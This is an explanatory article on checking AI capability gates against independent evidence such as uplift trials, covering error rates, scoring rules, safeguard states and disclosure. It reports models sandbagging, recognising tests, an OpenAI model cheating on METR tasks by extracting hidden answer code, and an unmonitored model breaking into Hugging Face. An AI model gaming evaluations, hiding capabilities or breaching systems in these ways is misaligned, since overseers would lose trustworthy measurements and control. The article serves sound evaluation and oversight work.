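# How to detect when an AI capability gate no longer agrees with independent evidence

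## Capability gates and how their error rates can shift

A capability gate is a test of an AI model whose result decides whether the developer may train the model further, deploy it, or release it with a given set of safeguards. Developers of the largest models run such tests for a few abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems and automating AI research. If the model's results stay below a threshold level of capability, the gate clears the model and lighter safeguards suffice. If the results reach the threshold, or the developer cannot rule out that the model has reached it, the gate flags the model, and stronger safeguards or a halt should follow.

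A capability gate can give wrong results from the start, or become less accurate later because people and models may respond to the consequences attached to its score. Evaluators can detect these errors by comparing gate results with independent evidence, such as trials with human participants, tests by outside teams, or records of what models did after release. Evidence is independent if it concerns the same capability but was neither used in the gate nor chosen by the gate's operator. The two sources diverge when they differ by more than their combined uncertainty. A divergence may mean that the gate has deteriorated, but several other faults can produce the same difference.

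### From threshold to decision

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide to current practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes how developers set a capability gate. They start with threat modelling, in which the developer and outside specialists write down how an attacker might proceed and which steps a model could make easier. Developers then specify the capability that would be intolerable without safeguards, and choose tests to show whether a model has it.

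The tests differ greatly in cost and in how strong a conclusion they can support. The cheapest compares a new model with an earlier one on benchmarks, which are standardised sets of questions or tasks. If the new model scores consistently lower than a model the developer already judged safe, that can be enough to clear it. More expensive tests check skills that experts regard as bottlenecks, such as guiding a novice through laboratory procedures. In the most demanding tests, people simulate large parts of an attack with and without the model. This measures uplift, which is the gain in a person's success from having the AI system, compared with having only other tools. In principle, a developer runs the expensive tests only when the cheap ones leave doubt, but in practice the different kinds often run side by side. If the earlier model was cleared by mistake, every clearance based on comparison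 with it rests on the same mistake.

Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, number of attempts, computing budget and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A model may score low because it lacks the skill, refuses to answer, or underperforms on purpose (sandbagging). The Frontier Model Forum lists checking for refusals and sandbagging among good practices.

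Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published a framework for such decisions since September 2023. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and no later version has come to light. It contains four thresholds, two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and one for automated research and development. For now Anthropic assesses the last of these on AI research alone, and considers it met in either of two cases:

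- Its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
- It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, and automated research is a plausible main cause, so that the trend would probably accelerate further.

Doubling here means making two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. If an ordinary year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

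That threshold is fairly exact, but the process for turning test results into a decision is much less so. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough from the thresholds, or if they had passed one but the required safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment had been done. The policy's first version went further. It committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In version 3.4, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

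The looseness had practical consequences in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that quotes Anthropic's amended prospectus, reports that the company determined it had met the threshold of doubled progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, and called that judgement uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but anyone who later checks the gate must know which one they are checking, since a finding about Mythos 5.2 bears on the judgement about that model and hardly at all on the forecast.

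A flag can also begin with uncertainty. On 7 August, OpenAI, whose *Preparedness Framework* (2025) plays the same role, announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. By 1 September, after further tests, the company had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold because, given suitable tools and access, it could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. The later tests supported the flag, but OpenAI ran them itself, so they are not independent evidence.

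### Two kinds of error

Suppose a gate has judged twenty models, and someone has since confirmed which of them had the capability. The counts below are invented.

| | Model has the capability | Model lacks the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Gate flags the model | 4 correct flags | 3 wrong flags |
| Gate clears the model | 1 missed capability | 12 correct clearances |

A missed capability, or false negative, occurs when the gate clears a model that has the capability. A wrong flag, or false positive, occurs when the gate flags a model that lacks it. Sensitivity is the share of capable models that the gate flags, here 4 of 5, or 80%. Specificity is the share of models without the capability that the gate clears, here 12 of 15, also 80%.

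A developer that flags models on slight suspicion will miss few capable models but wrongly flag many harmless ones. A rule that flags whatever the developer "cannot rule out" is designed to err in this direction. If the developer changes how much suspicion it requires before flagging a model, the two error rates move in opposite directions, even though the test is the same. A rise in wrong flags is therefore poor evidence that the gate has become worse if misses fell at the same time.

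### Constant error, decay and a changed world

Let *p(c)* be the chance that the gate flags a model whose true capability is *c*, and let *T* be the capability level the threshold is meant to mark. A perfect gate would have *p(c)* = 0 below *T* and *p(c)* = 1 from *T* upwards. Sensitivity is the average of *p(c)* over the models at or above *T*, and specificity is one minus the average over the models below it. These definitions help distinguish three situations that can all produce the same poor agreement between the gate and independent evidence.

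A gate may have been inaccurate since it was adopted. For example, its questions may have tested textbook knowledge when the real obstacle was laboratory skill, so *p(c)* was too low for some capable models at adoption and is just as low today. If no good uplift trial is available until the third year, the misses will not be discovered until then, and the gate will seem to have become less accurate even though only the evidence has improved.

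Decay means that *p(c)* itself has worsened since adoption. The gate is now more likely to miss a model as capable as one it would once have flagged, or to flag a model safely below the threshold. Comparing models of equal capability matters because average sensitivity also depends on which models are tested. Models just above the threshold are the hardest to tell from models just below it, so if many developers reach that level in one year, average sensitivity will fall even if *p(c)* has not changed.

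A gate's clearances can become less reliable even when its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The simplest way this happens is that capable models become more common. Suppose sensitivity and specificity both stay at 80%, as in the table, while the number of capable models among the twenty rises from 5 to 10 and then to 15. With 5 capable models, 1 of 13 clearances is wrong (about 8%). With 10, 2 of 10 are wrong (20%), and with 15, 3 of 7 are wrong (43%).

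The meaning of the threshold can also change. Uplift is measured against other tools, which improve over time. Each new model might add little compared with last year's models, even if the whole series adds a great deal. In its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic suggests guarding against this by measuring uplift relative to a world that has, for example, only the best AI models of 2023. Other changes are harder to address in a definition, such as new software that lets an old model carry out longer tasks than anyone could get it to do when it passed the gate.

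Saturated tests don't fit neatly into either of these cases. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of evaluation and safety research, reports an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that they no longer separated the best models well. A gate built on such a benchmark may flag every strong model, whether or not it has the capability in question. If the questions have not changed, the fault was in *p(c)* from the beginning, at levels of capability that no model had yet reached, so the gate has not decayed.

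The right fix depends on whether the gate's questions have leaked or its threshold has lost its meaning. A new threshold will not fix the first problem, and new questions will not fix the second.

### Why adoption itself can shift the rates

Goodhart's law, which comes from economic policy, holds that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. A gate is an unusual target, because its operator may have reason to want a low score. A flag is expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring for its more capable models adds roughly 20% to computing costs. Pressure on a gate can therefore push scores in either direction:

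- Developers may train or tune models towards the tests. Practice on similar tasks, done to make a better product, raises the score by more than the capability and leads to wrong flags. Training a model to refuse test-like questions lowers the score and leaves the skill in place, which leads to missed capabilities.
- Test items leak into training data. A model that has seen the answers looks more capable than it is, so leaks mostly produce wrong flags.
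- Testers may put less effort into elicitation when a high score is costly. Nobody has to cheat for this to happen; it is enough to stop trying once the result is convenient. The room for it is large. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, a model of that period, first exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. With better tools around it, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.
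- Developers rewrite thresholds. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, it lists updates to its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons. A gate can also disappear: the commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected when OpenAI left persuasion out of its second version, after setting a Critical threshold for it in the first. A revision may well correct a mistake, but error rates from before and after it do not refer to the same question.
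- Models may recognise that they are under test and behave differently, a possibility that Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own risk assessment.

These are reasons to expect decay, but they don't prove it. Ulurmak and Kurban make the same point about Goodhart effects in general: a symptom such as an inflated score does not identify the mechanism behind it, so the mechanism needs separate evidence. Some pressures also improve a gate. Elicitation methods get better with time, and a developer that applies the new ones will catch capable models that it would have missed when it adopted the gate.

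### No baseline, and a late and partial truth

Before a hospital adopts a blood test, its makers can try it on patients whose condition they already know. Many AI gates never had such a trial because nobody had a set of models known to have, or to lack, the ability to help with a catastrophe. These gates therefore have no error rates from before adoption to compare with today's. Developers also build many gates from benchmarks, which usually don't report uncertainty. A review cited by Ulurmak and Kurban covered 445 benchmark articles and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

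A developer may discover late that it has misjudged a model's capabilities. OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. The company corrected its estimate only after the break-in, though whether any formal gate had cleared the model is a separate question. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, Anthropic similarly acknowledged that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration in its own research immediately, and that it might again fail to recognise one in time.

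Error rates also have to be estimated from few models. Suppose independent evidence shows that five models are capable, and the gate had flagged four of them. The estimated sensitivity is 80%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99%. A gate whose sensitivity stays at 80% will still miss two or more of the next five capable models about 26% of the time. Two misses in five, though alarming, would therefore be weak evidence that the gate's sensitivity has fallen.

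A gate's missed capabilities are easier to discover than its wrong flags. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can establish lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds, because one success proves an ability, while any number of failures may only reflect poor elicitation. An outsider can therefore prove a missed capability with a single demonstration, but a wrong flag is almost impossible to prove. A wrong flag also causes no incident. The model stays behind strong safeguards and nothing happens, which is equally consistent with safeguards that worked and with a model that was never dangerous. Clearances are also easier to contradict than to confirm, so those that independent evidence has later settled are more likely to have been wrong. Anyone who simply counts a gate's known errors will therefore tend to conclude that gates understate capability, even if wrong flags are just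 as common.

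## Recording what a gate claims so that it can be checked later

A clearance is a statement that a model is "below the threshold". A trial with human participants measures the difference between two success rates, and an incident is a single event in which someone did or did not manage to do harm. Nobody can check the clearance against either until they work out what result it implies. "Below the threshold" could describe a model that helps nobody or one that falls just short, and trials of the two would give very different results. The phrase also doesn't specify who is using the model, with what tools, or for how long.

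In November 2026, Anthropic had participants work with Claude Mythos 5.2 on two demanding scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the submissions would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model did not reach CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. thezvi agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without an answer, no one could tell whether a later finding of 20 working days, or a feasibility score of 5, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

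### The prediction record

Before the independent evidence arrives, the gate's operator can solve this by writing down what that evidence should show if the clearance is right. The table gives such a record for an invented biology gate. The gate's threshold is an uplift of 15 percentage points in the share of novices who complete a harmless laboratory procedure that stands in for a dangerous one.

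| What to record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Snapshot of 3 March, with a digital fingerprint of its weights; second edition of the threshold |
| Safeguards | Off; the model still refused 1% of test requests |
| Tools | Web search and code execution |
| Attempts and budget | Ten attempts per task, up to $50 of computing each |
| Scoring rule | One success in ten counts as a pass; exploiting a flaw in the test counts as a failure, with a separate tally |
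| Assumed user | A biology graduate without laboratory experience, working alone for eight weeks |
| Predicted result | Uplift of 5 points over internet access alone (95% interval: −5 to 15) |
| Finding that overturns the clearance | A trial of this snapshot whose whole 95% interval lies above 15 points |

Most of these entries matter because a small change in one can change the result a lot. For instance, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow several attempts, according to Stein-Perlman (2025) in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. The result also depends on the assumed user. The Frontier Model Forum describes testers who simulate anyone from an amateur with common tools to an attacker able to remove a model's safety training, and a prediction about the amateur does not apply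 to the attacker.

The predicted result is the hardest entry to fill in because a developer has to translate a test score into an effect on people, which the Frontier Model Forum counts among the most challenging parts of an assessment. The interval around the prediction should cover uncertainty in that translation as well as the test's sampling error, since the uplift can be very uncertain even when the test score is precise.

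The predicted result and the finding that would overturn the clearance should be recorded separately, because a prediction can be wrong even when the clearance is still justified. If a developer predicts an uplift of 2 points, give or take 3, and a large trial finds 10, the developer has underestimated the model, but the uplift is still below a threshold of 15.

### Why the scoring rule belongs in the record

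In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on a set of software tasks to measure its 50% time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

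| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The same model has a horizon of about a day and a half of work or of several weeks, depending on how the scorer treats cheating. METR considers none of the three figures robust. The best scoring rule also depends on what the gate is for. A gate for automated research has reason to count a stolen answer as a failure, because the model has not shown that it can do the engineering. A gate for hacking ability might reasonably count the theft as evidence of skill. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so a record should include those too.

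METR still concluded, from the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A later measurement of a longer time horizon would therefore not refute METR's reasoning. A good record identifies the results that the conclusion depends on, so that a later check can test them.

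### Safeguards on and off

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tests of a model that refuses nothing from tests of the model with its trained refusals and filters in place. A capability gate is usually about the model without these safeguards. However, much of the evidence that might later contradict the gate comes from the model with safeguards, because ordinary users can only access that version, and Bowen and colleagues found that outside evaluators had mostly tested it too.

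Recording separate predictions for a model with and without its safeguards matters most when the model causes no incidents, because a lack of incidents could mean either that the model is harmless or that its safeguards work. The two cases call for different decisions. By Bowen and colleagues' reasoning, a developer might safely publish the weights of a model that lacks the capability, but should keep a capable model behind an interface, because anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing.

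A label such as "safeguards off" is too vague for this purpose. Meta tested models "without guardrails" that still refused requests, and Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version without specifying how often it refused. If testers score refusals as failures, the gate will understate the model's capability. The refusal rate is easy to measure and should be recorded with the score.

Bowen and colleagues point out that tests with safeguards on establish only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could cause, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. The developer should therefore date any prediction about the protected model and expect it to become outdated sooner than a prediction about the model without safeguards.

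### Which version the result describes

People often read a clearance as covering every version of a product, though the developer tested only one snapshot. In a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the stealth or the awareness of its own situation that it would need to do severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind also expected the argument to hold for the model's "immediate successors" within four months.

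In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) object that no measurable criterion supports this boundary. Developers keep updating models between major releases. Unless they control each change and test again after it, evidence about one version guarantees nothing about the next, however small the change. Planning, creativity and a grasp of what other people believe make a product more useful but also contribute to stealth and deception, so DeepMind is working to increase some of the abilities that its argument requires the models to lack.

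The software around a model can also change the result. Barrett and colleagues note that memory, tools and instructions may give a model knowledge of its situation that it did not show when tested without them. Some developers save effort by testing a nearby snapshot of the model and using automated measures to check that later changes stay within bounds, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that these techniques are not yet reliable.

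A dispute over Mythos 5.2 depended on whether evidence about one model applied to another. thezvi reports that METR estimated AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. The central estimate is close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, but it concerned a newer internal model. METR could test only an early version of the model from which Mythos 5.2 derives, and that version was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. thezvi considered the models close enough for the estimate to count against Anthropic's decision to clear Mythos 5.2. That may be right, but an outsider could not settle it without a record of how the versions differ. Public names don't reliably identify versions. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a separate safety page for an October update of two models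 that kept their old names.

Carrying a clearance over to later versions can be reasonable if the developer states it as a claim that can be proved wrong. After testing OpenAI's GPT-5, METR judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks through automated AI research or through models copying themselves out of control. METR later checked whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was such an increment, and found no risk-critical change in its architecture, its training incentives, or the access and tools available to it. Its estimated time horizon was 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, which was in line with the trend. A developer could similarly record that a clearance covers successors only up to a stated score, with stated tools, and until a stated date.

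### Comparing the prediction with the result

With a predicted result and an interval on record, the basic comparison takes one line:

*z* = (observed − predicted) / √(variance of observation + variance of prediction)

A 95% interval is about 3.9 standard errors wide, so the invented record's interval of −5 to 15 points gives a standard error of 5.1 points. The variance is the square of the standard error. If the prediction is right and both errors are independent and roughly normal, *z* falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about one time in twenty.

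Suppose a trial gives 200 novices the model and 200 the internet alone, and 35% succeed with the model against 15% without it. The observed uplift is 20 points, with a standard error of 4.2. The gap between this result and the gate's claim is 15 points, so *z* = 15 / √(5.1² + 4.2²), or about 2.3, and the trial and the gate diverge. With 60 people in each group and the same success rates, *z* would be only 1.6, too low to call a divergence with much confidence.

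Under the recorded rule, the larger trial does not overturn the clearance, because its 95% interval runs from about 12 to 28 points and so does not lie wholly above 15. If the developer had chosen to go by the estimate alone, 20 points would have overturned it. Either rule is defensible, and a cautious developer might even withdraw the clearance as soon as a trial can no longer rule out 15 points. But a developer that chooses its rule after seeing the result can pick one that gives the answer it wants.

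The formula fails in several situations that are common with capability gates.

A vague enough prediction agrees with almost any result, so agreement is no evidence for the gate's claim. If the developer had predicted an uplift between −15 and 25 points, for example, the larger trial would give a *z* of only 1.4. Because that interval reaches 25, the developer also could not have ruled out the threshold.

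The gate and the trial may measure different constructs, such as knowledge and laboratory skill. A large *z* for the difference between their results may then show only that one was converted to the other incorrectly. Barrett and colleagues found a similar gap in DeepMind's argument about stealth. The tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth that matters in deployment.

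Two teams that use the same weak prompts will both underestimate the model, so their results will agree and *z* will be near zero even though both are far from the truth. Correlated errors also partly cancel in the difference between the results, and the formula makes *z* too small because it doesn't account for this. Subtracting twice the covariance under the root corrects the formula but doesn't remove the shared bias. Barrett and colleagues published no numerical weights for their evidence, partly because the items overlapped and were not independent.

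Time horizons vary so widely that the comparison has to use logarithms, and even that may not be enough when the uncertainty is lopsided. If a record for GPT-5.6 Sol had predicted a horizon of 8 hours, with an interval from 4 to 16, *z* would be about 0.5 under METR's standard rule. Leaving out the cheating attempts gives about 1.2, but this is a poor approximation because the upper end of that interval is 160 times the estimate, while the estimate is less than six times the lower end. If the attempts count as successes, the horizon is at least 34 times the prediction, and there is no interval from which to calculate *z*.

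### What developers have published

In 2025 Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, reviewed how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported their tests for biological and cyber threats. The companies usually did not explain why their results indicated safety, even though the models often scored well. OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth, which OpenAI described as nearing saturation. OpenAI placed the model just short of its High threshold and did not say what result would have put it over. DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice biology tests without human scores for comparison. Anthropic gave cut-offs for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly did not explain what the cut-offs meant or which tests determined its conclusion.

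A conclusion can be right even if its explanation is missing. Stein-Perlman thought DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, even though DeepMind had not disclosed its thresholds for cyber either. But without those thresholds, nobody could say afterwards which new result would count against the clearance.

For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that its test based on LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical biology research tasks, was saturated and that it no longer considered the test valid for ruling out a dangerous capability. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic's report on the Claude 4 models put them below the threshold without mentioning this earlier judgment. It is therefore unclear whether a high LAB-Bench score for Claude 4 would contradict the clearance or have no bearing on it.

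Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its new models, had improved in some respects by 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two have identical weights but different safeguards, and identifies which one each evaluation used. It is also more open about a saturated test, a simulated influence campaign in which a version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. Readers can dispute this reasoning because it is stated, but it would be more convincing if Anthropic had decided in advance how to treat a high score on a saturated test.

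Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 comes closest to stating what finding would overturn its conclusions. For novel weapons, the company argues that the model did not improve on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, which implies that a model without those weaknesses might cross the threshold. For automated research, the company relies on the doubling already in its policy, which gives later reviewers a number to test.

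Other clearances depend on comparisons with models cleared earlier. In June Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In July it kept Claude Opus 5 below the same threshold because it assessed the model's chemical and biological risk as no higher than that of Mythos 5, so the doubt about the June clearance also applies to the July one.

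*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as placing both models at Critical for cybersecurity and at High for biology and chemistry. On biology, thezvi doubted that the models deserved the Critical label but was not confident that they didn't. A careful reader would probably be similarly unsure, given a verdict and some scores but no stated finding that would change the verdict.

### The case for withholding detail

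Developers have reasons not to publish everything. A full account of a biology test could help the people the gate is meant to stop, and published test questions end up in training data. Developers also have reason to withhold commercial secrets and details of internal security systems. METR considers it very reasonable for developers to check outside reports for such material. It understood informally that OpenAI was reviewing the Sol report for confidentiality, and it changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But METR also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

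Partial disclosure can address many of these concerns. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a developer acknowledge the withheld evidence, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access. Bowen and colleagues propose that companies share detailed methods and results with government bodies when full publication is unsafe.

The Frontier Model Forum raises a different objection, which applies to any plan written in advance. It accepts that registering methods and scoring criteria beforehand guards against fishing for a convenient result, but argues that a fixed plan may be undesirable because the field is young and testers often discover flaws in a design only while running it. This is a good argument against fixing the design of the gate's own test in advance. It is a much weaker argument against a prediction record, because a developer can complete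 the record after its tests are over, as long as it does so before the trial or red-team result arrives. If a mistake turns up later, the developer can add a dated correction and keep the original.

Secrecy is easier to justify for some entries than for others. The test questions, the prompts and the laboratory protocol may have to stay private. But an attacker would learn very little from a sentence such as "we would withdraw this clearance if a trial showed an uplift above 15 points", and anyone checking the gate later will need that entry most.

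## Comparing gate results with trials of human uplift

An uplift trial is the most direct check on a capability gate. Researchers recruit people who resemble the gate's assumed user and give them all the same task. Everyone can use the usual tools, and a randomly chosen half can also use the AI system. Because assignment is random, the difference between the two groups' success rates estimates how much the system helped.

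Developers mostly base their verdicts on a model's score on written questions, from which they infer whether the model would help somebody. But a score only shows that the model can answer a well-put question. A person who wants its help also has to think of the question, notice when the answer is wrong, and carry out the advice by hand. An uplift trial tests all of this together, so it can show whether the developer's inference was right.

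Inferring human uplift from benchmark scores mattered less when models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks. A co-author of the largest laboratory trial, writing for METR, explains that developers could use such results to help rule out risk. By early 2025 this no longer worked. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, and nobody knew how much a model with that score would help a person who had never worked in a laboratory.

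### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five laboratory tasks. Together, the tasks model the reconstruction of a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins.

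The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to have internet access only and 77 to also have access to the current models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. The primary outcome, which the team had registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production.

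| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (*P* = 0.059) |
| Cell culture, those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (*P* = 0.025) |

On the primary outcome, the group with AI did slightly worse, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. The cell culture result is more favourable, but it reaches significance only when the analysis excludes people who missed sessions, which loses part of the protection against bias that randomisation provides. The team also made no correction for testing several tasks.

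There were other signs of a modest benefit. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the results, the team fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of any benefit was 85.5%.

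Active Site designed and ran the trial, so the result counts as independent evidence about the developers' gates. One reservation is that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though it had no authority over the design.

### What a trial of this size can detect

The team had planned for far more successes, assuming that 18.8% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference 90% of the time. With very few successes in either group, a trial of the same size is much less able to show whether AI helped.

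If *p₀* is the success rate without AI and *p₁* the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p₀*(1 − *p₀*) + *p₁*(1 − *p₁*)] / (*p₁* − *p₀*)²

The value 1.645 is for a one-sided 5% test, in which a difference in AI's favour counts as significant only if chance would produce one at least that large no more than one time in twenty. The value 0.842 sets the power, the probability of detecting a real difference, at 80%. The table applies this formula to the 6.6% success rate that Active Site observed without AI.

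| True success rate with AI | Power with 77 people per group | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | about 810 |
| 13% (double) | 40% | about 250 |
| 20% (triple) | 80% | about 76 |
| 27% (four times) | 97% | about 38 |
| 33% (five times) | over 99% | about 25 |

The trial could therefore reliably detect only a rise to about 20% or more. The threshold is closer to 22% because the team used Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts but is more cautious. If AI had doubled the success rate, the trial would more likely than not have missed it.

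Even so, the result makes an uplift of 15 percentage points, the threshold in the invented prediction record, very unlikely for these novices with these models. The observed difference was −1.4 points, and a standard method for small counts gives a 95% interval from about −10 to 7 points, so an uplift of 5 points remains quite possible. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also takes the result as some assurance that there was no large effect.

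*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends turning this kind of reasoning into a formal equivalence test, in which researchers state in advance how much uplift would be acceptable and claim safety only if the data exclude anything larger. It also recommends that trials have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold gain. The Active Site trial was large enough to meet that standard. A gate meant to catch a doubling would need a trial more than three times as large, even at 80% power.

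Ratios need particular care when success is this rare. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts for the three core tasks:

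| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The other 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. A trial of this size would have detected a true success rate of 27% about 97% of the time, so low power cannot explain the miss. The forecasters had overestimated both the novices' ability and how much AI would help them.

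How accurate the forecasts look also depends on whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio. The virologists were furthest from the actual success rates, but their median forecasts imply that AI multiplies success by about 1.3, close to the trial's pooled estimate. The superforecasters came closer on the rates but expected AI to double success.

After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to suppose that a repeat of the trial found 25% succeeding with AI and 5% without, they gave a median of 0.7%. They evidently considered the trial relevant to real danger, though a fivefold uplift only about doubled their estimate.

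### Strong answers on screen, weak results in the laboratory

Novices gained much more from AI when the tasks stayed on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The study was run by researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, and their partners. Novices with AI beat those with only the internet on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments, novices with AI scored 0.277, compared with 0.051 for those with only the internet and 0.222 for experts.

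Zhang and colleagues summarise the gain as 4.16-fold (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or about 3.4-fold. The gain is large, although the study had only 57 participants, and ten of them alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned.

The two studies used several of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so model generation does not explain the contrast. They measured different abilities, answering questions and working in a laboratory. If they had measured the same ability, comparing the 3.4-fold gain with the laboratory trial's 1.4 on a logarithmic scale would give a *z* of roughly 2.2, enough to call a divergence. The comparison suggests that a developer who infers practical assistance directly from computer-based results may overstate it considerably.

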